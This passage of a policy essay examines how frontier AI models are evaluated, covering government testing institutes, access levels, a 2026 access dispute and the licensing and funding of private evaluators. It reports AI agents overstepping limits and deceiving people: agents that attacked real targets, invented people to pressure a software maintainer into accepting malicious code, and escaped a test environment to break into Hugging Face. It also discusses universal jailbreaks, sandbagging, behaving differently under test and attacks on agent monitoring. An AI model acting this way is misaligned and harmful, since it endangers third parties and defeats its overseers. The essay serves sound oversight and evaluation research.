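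That is strong evidence that models help people write protocols, but the evidence that they help people carry them out is weaker. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a model could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. This may be because diligent people both use the model more and succeed more often. AISI cannot run a study like this for every danger, so it uses the results to learn which automated test scores should cause concern, then watches for those scores in later models.

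In safeguard tests, AISI's staff pose as attackers and try to make the model break its developer's rules. A successful technique is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works on many kinds of harmful request. By the end of 2025, AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. A pass-or-fail result would therefore have been of little use to developers, so AISI measured how much effort a jailbreak took. For biological requests, an expert needed ten minutes to jailbreak one model and more than seven hours to jailbreak another released six months later.

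The ten-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, which points to a problem with measuring effort. Seven hours is how long the first attacker needed, but if that attacker publishes the method before the developer fixes the flaw, the next one may need only minutes.

AISI arranges its tests in tiers to save time. The automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a written report. If they produce a surprising result, the institute spends another week or two on closer work, using prompts and attacks tailored to the model. Full red-teaming and uplift studies can take several weeks, so AISI reserves them for large jumps in capability or worrying earlier findings. The weakness of this scheme is that if the quick tests miss a danger, the slower ones may never be run. AISI treats the size of that problem as an open scientific question.

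### Who sees the results

AISI aims to report its findings to the developer before release, while the company can still fix any problems. The American centre works similarly. In 2025 it found flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that browses the web and acts for its user. The flaws could have let an attacker take control of the computer systems the agent was using, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

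The government may learn things the developer does not, because some findings involve national security. AISI was still deciding how to share such findings with companies when it described its process. Its directors also write to the head of government, and in November they published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

The public learns the least about the tests. techUK (2024), a trade body for technology companies, explained early on that AISI would keep its methods confidential to prevent manipulation of the tests, and would publish selected results without commercial secrets or sensitive material. The trends report likewise withholds the details of the most dangerous tasks and calls the models in the jailbreak comparison A and B. Readers learn that breaking the safeguards took about 40 times as much effort after six months,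 but not which developers built the models.

There are good reasons for this secrecy, but outsiders must take much of the evidence on trust. AISI does publish Inspect, the software it writes its tests in, and several other national institutes use it. The international network of institutes completed its first guidance on good practice in July, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Other evaluators can therefore copy the method even when they cannot check a particular result.

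An institute can report more openly on a model when it doesn't depend on a company for access. In September 2025 the American centre published a detailed comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. It needed no agreement, because DeepSeek had published the weights. Under a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre had an obvious reason to publish this, since its duties include defending American technology against foreign regulation. But anyone with enough computing power can download the same weights and check the result.

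### Levels of access

When a model refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent, a tester who can only send it questions does not know whether the model is unable to answer or has been trained to refuse. Testing a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, would usually show which explanation is correct.

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. With black-box access, evaluators send inputs and read outputs, possibly from a helpful-only version. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings and the ability to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the evaluators' own data. White-box access gives a full view of those workings. The level of access is separate from how much information the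 company shares about the model, since a company could allow deep access and share few documents, or the reverse.

| Access | What evaluators can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| The public product only | Ask questions after release, within the product's filters and usage limits | How the product treats ordinary users, too late to affect the release |
| Queries before release | Send prompts to the model and read its answers | Whether it has obvious dangers or weak safeguards |
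| Versions with safeguards removed | Switch off filters and use a helpful-only model | Roughly what the model can do, and how much the safeguards hold back |
| Limited internals and fine-tuning | See the probabilities behind its words and train it further | How likely rare answers are, and what someone who modified the model could get |
| Full internals | Inspect and alter its internal states | Whether there are signs of behaviour that no prompt has brought out |
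| Internal information | Read about training data, safeguards and the company's own tests | Whether the company's claims hold up, and where its tests have gaps |

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, or part of a word, before it produces one. An evaluator who can see these probabilities can estimate the chance of a dangerous answer that would appear only once in a thousand attempts, without having to ask the same question thousands of times.

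AISI asks companies for a helpful-only version of the model, the ability to turn safeguards on and off, fine-tuning access, and regular discussions with the company's own testers. Evaluators often receive less. Charnock and colleagues surveyed public reports by companies and evaluators and found that access varied between evaluations. Evaluators were often restricted to black-box access, could not verify much of what companies told them, and had days rather than weeks for testing. AISI and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

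The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues found no company that had given outsiders more than that. Less than a week is too short for AISI's quickest tier once checks and a written report are included. In that time the institute can run its prepared questions and look for obvious flaws, but it has little time to design a new test or repeat one that failed. Twenty business days would leave room for that work, though perhaps not for an uplift study.

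OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI and the American centre details of how their safeguards worked and the known weaknesses. As of January 2026, however, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model. Their survey relied on public information, so companies may have granted more access than it shows.

Companies have reason to be cautious, because analysts can work out parts of a model's design from the probabilities it returns, and a helpful-only version would help a real attacker. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators reach it through a controlled connection. They consider fine-tuning and access to probabilities "clearly within reach" for frontier companies.

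Their case is more convincing on secrecy than on time. Four weeks of testing per model matters a lot to a company that releases several a year, and the model may change so much during testing that the tested version is no longer the one on sale. AISI has considered doing most of its work on an earlier, similar version, but nobody has settled how similar it would have to be.

### The access dispute of autumn 2026

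All of this assumes that the developer is free to share its model. In July 2026, however, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. In early August the White House invited AI companies to review a framework for testing models (SiliconANGLE, *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework*, 2026). It finalised the voluntary framework that month but did not release the text, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The British government therefore had no public document setting out when its testers would get access.

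Kelly (2026) reported on 9 September, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release evaluations for the first time. On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

The explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior official justified it by saying "they're American companies" and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Reuters reported in *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) that the aim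 was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

Anthropic appeared to have complied. It had announced that only a set of American organisations could use Mythos 5.1, and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to comment to Politico.

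On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. Developers could now give the British government early access to their models without coming into conflict with the White House, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The reversal did not require them to give access. The White House and the two companies did not immediately comment.

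Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. AISI already lacked access to Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, so the interruption lasted longer for Anthropic's models. Its length is also a poor measure of the loss, because a pre-release test is most useful in the weeks before a launch, and a model released during the interruption could no longer have one.

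The White House had some reason to put American tests first. A model that can find unknown software flaws is dangerous in the wrong hands, and a government might reasonably want to repair its own systems before anyone abroad has the model. AISI had also reported in August that agents had acted against real people during one of its tests. But testers with different methods find different flaws, and the American centre has a much smaller budget than its British counterpart. American tests could have gone first without shutting AISI out if the companies had allowed enough time for both before launch.

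The dispute shows that AISI's access depends on the goodwill of more than the two parties that signed the agreement. AISI had cooperated with Anthropic for years, yet a request from a third party was enough to interrupt the arrangement. No one had to explain the decision to AISI, because it had no right to the model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that the institute can no longer take privileged access for granted, and note that giving it a legal right to access would require legislation.

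This dependence could also affect what an institute is willing to publish, since a company embarrassed by a report might withhold its next model. There is no good evidence that this has happened. AISI named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its August incident report, and the American request is enough to explain the September refusals without assuming retaliation. But under a voluntary arrangement a company can refuse access for any reason, and outsiders cannot tell whether a refusal is retaliatory. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which AISI published the day after the reported reversal, states that AISI is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers.

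### The EU's right to evaluate

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the European Commission, acting through the AI Office, evaluate a general-purpose model without the company's consent. The Commission can do this to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the documents it has already demanded are not enough. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

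The AI Office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then request access through a programming interface or by "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". It can appoint outside experts who are independent of AI developers to do the testing. The formalities resemble those for requesting documents, except that any structured dialogue beforehand covers the company's internal tests and safeguards.

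A developer that denies access risks the same fine as one that ignores a request for documents, which can reach 3% of worldwide turnover for a large company. If the White House asked an American company to withhold a model from the Commission, the company would have to weigh that request against a fine that could reach hundreds of millions of euros. When the White House made the same request about Britain's AISI, there was no legal penalty for refusing AISI access.

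But the power in Article 92 is mainly useful after a model's release, because the Act largely excludes earlier work, so it does not give the EU the kind of access AISI lost in September. It is also meant for cases where the Commission doubts compliance or suspects a systemic risk, while AISI tests new models routinely. In Europe, outsiders' access before release depends more on the code of practice. The code calls for "appropriate" access but, according to Charnock and colleagues, does not define the word in practical terms.

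A legal right to access also cannot guarantee the help that makes an evaluation good. AISI's staff want regular conversations with the people who know the model best, but a company under investigation might provide only the access the law requires. Voluntary access can therefore produce better evidence while it lasts. The strongest arrangement would probably combine a legal minimum that no company could refuse with voluntary cooperation beyond it. Neither Britain nor the United States has such a minimum, and the EU's mostly takes effect after a model is released.

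### What a clean result is worth

Tests are much better at showing that a model has a capability than at showing that it lacks one. If a model completes a cyberattack on a simulated network, testers know that it can do so at least under those conditions. If it fails, they may have used poor prompts, given it the wrong tools or stopped too soon. At AISI, two weeks of work on the software around one model raised its success rate on a set of cyber tasks by almost ten percentage points without changing the model itself. AISI acknowledges that it may generally underestimate models' maximum capabilities.

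Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour by chance. If an agent does something dangerous in a fraction *p* of its runs, the probability that *n* independent runs all miss it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. AISI repeated most of the tasks in its trends report ten times for each model. Ten runs have about a 74% chance of missing a behaviour that occurs in 3% of runs. To be 95% confident that a behaviour occurs in fewer than 1% of runs, a tester would need about 300 runs without seeing it, and the result would apply only to that task and set-up.

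An incident at AISI in July 2026 shows that such behaviour can appear when evaluators are not looking for it. The institute was comparing cyber ranges and ran its challenge 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the open internet and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full capabilities. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

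In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm but said the margin between failure and success was sometimes narrow. Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. They were pursuing the goal of the exercise, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to believe they could not reach it by the intended route. The faulty prompt does not fully explain the incident, because some agents behaved this way with correct instructions.

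GPT-5.6 Sol crossed the line in one of 35 runs (about 3%), so a test of ten runs would probably have missed this behaviour. Mythos 5 crossed it in nine of 43. These rates are rough, and the runs were not independent, because some agents found and used accounts that earlier agents had left. The rates also come from a test with unusual permissions, and AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

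The incident shows that deeper access involves a tradeoff, because removing safeguards makes a test more informative but an accident more dangerous. AISI's general security monitoring noticed the activity after about three days, and staff stopped the runs within an hour, but the institute had no system for monitoring the evaluation live. It paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By 1 October it had added live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access and could resume most of its evaluations, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). For part of September, Britain was not running its highest-risk cyber tests and had no pre-release access to Anthropic's newest model.

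### Models that behave differently under test

A test is a good guide to ordinary use only if the model behaves the same way in both. Models can sometimes recognise a test, and their written reasoning may mention it. A model that behaved well because it recognised a test might behave worse after release. Apollo raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests. A related concern is sandbagging, when a model deliberately underperforms. AISI found that models could sometimes sandbag when instructed to, but by the end of 2025 it had seen no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

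The July incident raised the opposite problem, that a model might behave badly in a test because it believes the people in it are fictional. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation in simulation. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other developers.

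Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence, even if the developer objects that the model knew it was a test. They have a good case, because a model that wrongly decides a real person is simulated can do real damage. Evaluators should be equally cautious about good behaviour. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models did better than Mythos 5, but that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this came from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from training, but it may disappear if it came from awareness.

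### When results expire

A test result describes a particular version of a model with particular tools and safeguards. AISI lists changes that could justify retesting, such as adding web search, a longer context window, or an option for customers to fine-tune the model. A result can also go out of date without any change by the developer, because outsiders find a new jailbreak or build better software for running agents. On one public set of programming tasks in late 2024, the best such software achieved success rates almost 40% higher than the best model with only basic tools.

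In AISI's tests up to the end of 2025, the length of the cyber tasks that models could complete unaided doubled roughly every eight months, so a reassuring result for one model was weak evidence about the developer's next one. More recently, AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had cyber abilities similar to those of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Even if evaluators correctly find that a company's safeguards keep a dangerous skill out of attackers' reach, attackers may be able to download an open-weight model with the same skill within about half a year and remove its safeguards themselves.

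## Who licenses, chooses and pays private evaluators

Test results go out of date within months, so someone has to keep repeating the tests, and the state institutes are too small to do this alone. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) cites a tracker in which the average gap between a leading laboratory's releases is about two months. Other businesses then build the models into products with their own risks, such as tutoring software.

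Private evaluators offer extra capacity because they can hire faster than a civil service and pay more, and some of the most experienced testers already work for them. These evaluators include METR, a US non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, and SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. But private evaluators have no mandate from voters, and they need an income. How far a government can rely on their findings depends on who designates them as competent, who assigns them to a company, who pays them and who checks their work.

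### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024), the main study of public and private auditing for AI, compares nine auditing regimes. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's regime for large online platforms.

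The researchers used rough proxies to score each industry as low, medium or high on several factors. For uncertainty about risk, for example, the proxies were the length of the relevant international standards and the share still in development. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing where four factors, which the paper together calls "criticality", were high: uncertainty about the risks, potential harm to outsiders, the cost of verifying compliance, and the sensitivity of the information. They also did more in concentrated markets, where they have only a few firms to examine.

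In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, which are numerous and mostly harmless, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the public body judges only the auditors.

Stein and colleagues turn this pattern into a three-step procedure. A government first asks how critical an audit is, because a critical audit calls for a public body or an auditor appointed by one. It then asks who has, or could build, the staff, skills and access to do the work efficiently. Finally, it picks the type of auditor that suits both answers. The answers can differ between kinds of audit and between stages of the same audit.

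Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take a direct part in frontier AI tests that need access to a model's internals or touch on national security. Private firms under public oversight could audit a company's governance, do most security audits and run standard question sets. Stein and colleagues think governments should let companies pick their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised. The most dangerous abilities of frontier models meet neither condition, yet companies still usually pick who tests for those abilities.

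The study also estimates that a public body in the United States or the EU could need hundreds of auditing staff. The researchers scaled staff numbers from the other industries to the revenue of the American generative AI industry, then about $25 billion a year. The estimates ranged from fewer than 30 people on the accounting model to between 1,250 and 2,000 on the nuclear cybersecurity model, although only about 40 people actually audit nuclear cybersecurity. Among the three industries that ranked highest on criticality and market concentration, medical devices gave the lowest estimate, 100 to 200 people. The researchers call these figures rough, and revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits an industry needs. Still, 200 people would be far more than the American testing centre could afford, because its $10 million budget would come to $50,000 per person a year, with nothing left for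 computing.

The study did not measure whether any of the nine regimes worked. It assumed that a regime works when its auditors suit the conditions of the industry, and it found that certain conditions and public involvement tend to go together. Governments may have taken charge of aviation safety because crashes frightened voters rather than because public auditors are better. A public role can also be weaker than it looks. Before two Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the plane's certification to Boeing's own employees. The study is therefore a good guide to where governments have wanted public auditors, but only weak evidence that governments were right to want them.

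### Who designates them

American states have been the first to legislate on private AI evaluators. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating independent verification organisations and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. Applicants must demonstrate competence and submit the metrics and methods they propose to use.

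The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) sets no date for the first designations and states that no developer has to hire a designated organisation. A developer might still want to hire one, because a court can treat an audit done to the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone sues over harm from the developer's system.

An earlier version of the bill would have created a commission to write standards for assessing AI systems, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law instead directs the agency to draw on existing standards and convene working groups, which must include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. This is cheaper than a new commission, but it lets the industry help decide what counts as a competent examiner.

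A companion law, AB 1405, covers auditors who check whether a company's AI controls comply with state law. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 1 January 2029 nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit in California without registering. Registered auditors may not seek a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their objectivity. Auditors register by supplying information and paying a fee, and the number they receive does not certify their competence.

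Connecticut passed HB 5222 in May 2026, now law as the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026). It sets up a pilot in which the Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five verification organisations. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) adds that a university policy institute will evaluate the pilot and make recommendations. The pilot will last four years, and companies that pass can earn seals of approval, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. set to launch first state AI safety testing program*. Companies choose whether to take part. Fathom, an advocacy group that sponsored California's SB 813, said in a statement that the principle is for the government to set the safety outcomes and for licensed experts to verify whether a company meets them.

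Illinois will require frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year to hire an independent auditor annually. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law, SB 315, in July 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audit duty begins a year later, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation of the act and up to $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

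| Law | Who approves the evaluator | Must a company undergo an evaluation? | Main date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Government Operations Agency | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Nobody, but auditors must register with the same agency | No | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Department of Consumer Protection, up to five organisations | No | Passed in May 2026, four-year pilot |
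| Illinois SB 315 | Nobody, though the auditor must be competent and financially independent | Yes, every year for large frontier developers | Audits from 1 January 2028 |

California and Connecticut are setting up ways to approve evaluators, but companies don't have to hire them. Illinois will require audits without any authority having approved the auditors. A developer could hire a California-designated organisation for its Illinois audit, but California's criteria are not due until the day the Illinois duty begins, so none may be available for the first round. At the federal level, the July FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to use organisations licensed by the Commerce Department.

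The Illinois audit is also narrow. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the act, which mainly requires it to publish and follow its own safety framework. A company with a weak framework could pass by following it.

Designation is useful if regulators can tell from it what an evaluator is able to do. Kalkar and colleagues recommend designating organisations for particular kinds of work, so that approval to assess AI tutors in classrooms would not qualify a firm to test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. A general licence would be simpler to administer, but it would let a firm with a good record in one field sell evaluations in another.

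### Who assigns them to a company

A list of competent evaluators does not settle which of them examines a given company. At present the company usually decides.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon made a similar promise. Embedded evaluators have employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and usually work in its offices. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that outsiders need this access to judge how a company uses its most capable models internally. Testing a model remotely would not show, for instance, whether anyone reads the alerts when an AI agent does something dangerous inside the company.

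Two small trials preceded the promises. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI after its agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. Because they had so much material, they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The trials show that embedded evaluators can find real problems, but each took place on terms the company being evaluated had agreed to.

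Anthropic later partnered with the consulting firm Accenture on an embedded evaluation practice. Accenture also sells services built on Anthropic's models, so it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with the company it will evaluate. Kalkar and colleagues would bar evaluators from selling advice to companies they evaluate, a rule they take from US law on financial auditors. They also report that disputes over who may publish findings already threaten the independence of these arrangements, and fear that embedding will make evaluation on the developer's terms seem normal.

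Charnock and colleagues propose terms that would meet part of this objection. Evaluators would publish detailed reports at least quarterly and keep editorial control, and the developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information. An evaluator can also work inside a company that did not choose it. American bank examiners work inside banks, but the government appoints them. An embedded evaluator assigned by a public body could have both the access that Charnock and colleagues want and the independence that Kalkar and colleagues want, but neither company has promised such an arrangement.

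The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the voluntary framework that leading companies signed on 29 September 2026, also leaves companies to hire their own auditors. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors a month earlier, when it is hard to judge which skills will be relevant. The deadline will probably favour large firms that can sign a contract in December over specialists that would have to recruit.

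In the EU, who chooses the evaluator depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Companies that sign the code of practice commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models, and they find the evaluators themselves. A company that searches early and cannot find anyone suitable is exempt, in recognition that evaluators may be scarce. When the AI Office uses its own power to evaluate a model, it can appoint the experts itself. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million for technical help with risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The winning contractors work for the AI Office rather than the developer. Of the arrangements in force, this is the closest to having a public body assign evaluators, although the AI Office need not use it for every model.

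### Who pays

An evaluator that depends on a company for repeat business has a reason to be lenient, even if the company never asks for leniency. The evaluator knows it may lose the next contract if its report is harsh, and the company can see from published work which evaluators are harsh.

Credit rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled mortgages into securities and paid an agency to rate how safe they were. Kalkar and colleagues recount that a bank could go to another agency if the first did not give it the top AAA rating. Investors relied on the ratings, and the value of the securities collapsed when the housing market did. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported in 2011 that the agency Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006.

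The US government had formally recognised these agencies, but that did not prevent the failure. The agencies also used models that badly underestimated how far house prices could fall across the country at once, so even an honest agency using them would have issued many bad ratings. Both problems could recur in AI evaluation.

California's SB 813 lets a designated organisation charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, provided that payment does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but the organisation can still hope to be hired again, which is what made the rating agencies lenient. The Illinois requirement that auditors be "financially independent" raises a similar difficulty, because the developer hires the auditor.

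Even an evaluator that charges no fee can depend on the developer. METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models in its investigation at the company, according to the Office of Senator Jerry McNerney's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR did its analysis with a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. There is no sign that this distorted the findings, but few non-profits could afford such an investigation without the company's help.

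The best experimental evidence on choosing and paying auditors comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to hire private firms for environmental audits and submit the results. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year trial with the state's pollution regulator at 473 factories. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old rules. At the others, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements soon after the auditors' visits, and in the second year auditors earned more for accurate readings.

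Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, which would be unlikely if they had measured honestly. The new rules made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. Factories under the new rules also reduced their pollution by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants.

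The trial tested random assignment, central payment and repeat measurements together, so it cannot show how much assignment would have achieved alone. The engineers could also put a probe in the same chimney to check whether the auditor had told the truth, an advantage that AI evaluation lacks. The factories had reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them. A state that copied only the payment rules would probably see a smaller effect.

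Politics can also stall reform. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a public board assign credit rating agencies to rate the kinds of securities that had failed. The final law required only a study, and issuers still generally choose and pay their raters.

### Who checks their work

Someone has to check that evaluators did what they were hired to do. For audits of American public companies, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board does this. Congress created it in 2002 after accounting scandals such as Enron. The board inspects samples of auditors' work and can discipline firms that fall short.

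The state AI laws contain weaker versions. In California, the agency can suspend or end a designation for reasons including misrepresentation, conflicts of interest and lapses in cybersecurity. Each designated organisation must report annually on its methods and changes to its funding. Under AB 1405, people can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. These powers depend heavily on what evaluators disclose about themselves and on complaints, which a company is unlikely to make about a generous report it has just received.

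Kalkar and colleagues would have an oversight body review a mix of randomly chosen evaluations, those with serious consequences, and those that drew credible complaints. An evaluator whose conclusions went beyond its evidence would have to repeat the work at its own expense, and it could lose its designation after repeated failures. They also suggest borrowing a practice from forensic laboratories, where supervisors slip test samples with known answers into the ordinary workload.

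Something similar is possible with AI. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three succeeded. The fourth, which could only query the model and had no access to its training data, failed. An oversight body could use such models to compare evaluators, though only on the kinds of flaw that the examiners thought to plant. The result also suggests that a competent team can fail for lack of access.

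### A pooled fund and its limits

Kalkar and colleagues propose that AI companies should no longer choose their evaluators or pay them directly. Legislation would require the companies to pay fees in advance into a common fund, on a sliding scale based on how much evaluation work their systems required. The oversight body would decide which organisations qualified as evaluators. A separately governed fund administrator would collect the fees, then choose and pay an evaluator for each job.

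Evaluators would bid for a job by submitting a plan that stated the question, the version of the system, the methods and the access they needed. A committee would reject technically inadequate bids before comparing prices. If several organisations qualified, it would rotate the work or hold a competition. The company could object to its evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or lack of qualifications, but could not name a replacement. The administrator would pay at agreed stages, such as delivery of the evidence, whatever the findings were. Some of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat tests and incident investigations, which neither companies nor the original evaluators could block.

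Parts of this scheme already work elsewhere. Companies pay compulsory fees to support the accounting oversight board, and since 1992 drug companies have paid fees that help fund the US Food and Drug Administration's review of their products. But the paper acknowledges that most of the bodies the AI scheme needs do not exist or have no mandate for this work. Some of its authors work for organisations in the evaluation business, which could gain from guaranteed income. However, the Gujarat trial tested the fund's central features, so the case for the fund does not depend on these authors' opinions.

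Suppose each qualified evaluator has an 80% chance of spotting a serious flaw, and that their mistakes are independent. If a company could try five evaluators and publish only the most favourable report, it would be able to publish one that missed the flaw about 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵), because only one of the five would need to miss it. If the company were assigned a single evaluator, that figure would fall to 20%.

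If the available methods are so poor that each evaluator has only a 10% chance of spotting the flaw, shopping around would almost guarantee a clean report, but an assigned evaluator would still give one 90% of the time. Assigning evaluators therefore helps most when the methods already work.

Evaluators often have no agreed method for assessing the gravest risks. The EU's code of practice calls for "state of the art" methods of modelling risk, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) finds no consensus on what these are. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways components can fail and assigning a probability to each. Nobody can write such a list for a general-purpose model that millions of people use for purposes its developer did not foresee.

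Kalkar and colleagues accept this. They want research bodies to validate methods and new duties to be phased in as the methods improve. They would also let evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. Without that option, a company could pass by withholding information. The regulator would get an honest report but no answer, which is still better than a confident conclusion based on a method nobody has checked.

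Staffing is a second limit, because the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of frontier companies and their contractors. Many evaluators share professional networks and views about which risks matter, so they probably tend to miss the same problems. Stricter rules on conflicts of interest would shrink the pool further. The fund would pay for training and for grants to new entrants, but these would take time to produce experienced evaluators.

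Kalkar and colleagues would extend verification beyond frontier models to ordinary products used in schools, offices and public services, with compulsory checks only for risky uses. They have a good reason, since such products may harm people long before any catastrophe. But checking them would require some of the same scarce staff needed for frontier models. It would be more realistic to start the fund with the few largest developers and add other sectors as evaluators with the right expertise become available.

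Starting small would leave the fund dependent on a few companies. The accounting board collects fees from thousands of companies, while a frontier AI fund would collect them from perhaps half a dozen, so one company that refused to pay or challenged its fee in court could cause a large budget shortfall. Collecting fees in advance and keeping a reserve would reduce this risk. With a fund, evaluators would no longer depend on any one customer, but they would still depend on the industry, whose members could lobby together for lower fees and a smaller programme.

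A state could start assigning auditors to developers before it built the rest of the system. Illinois, whose first compulsory audits come in January 2028, could amend its law before then so that a public official draws each developer's auditor from a list of qualified firms and the developer pays a fixed fee through the state. This would stop developers from choosing auditors they expect to be lenient, though it would not give the auditors better tests.

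## Who decides how much risk is acceptable

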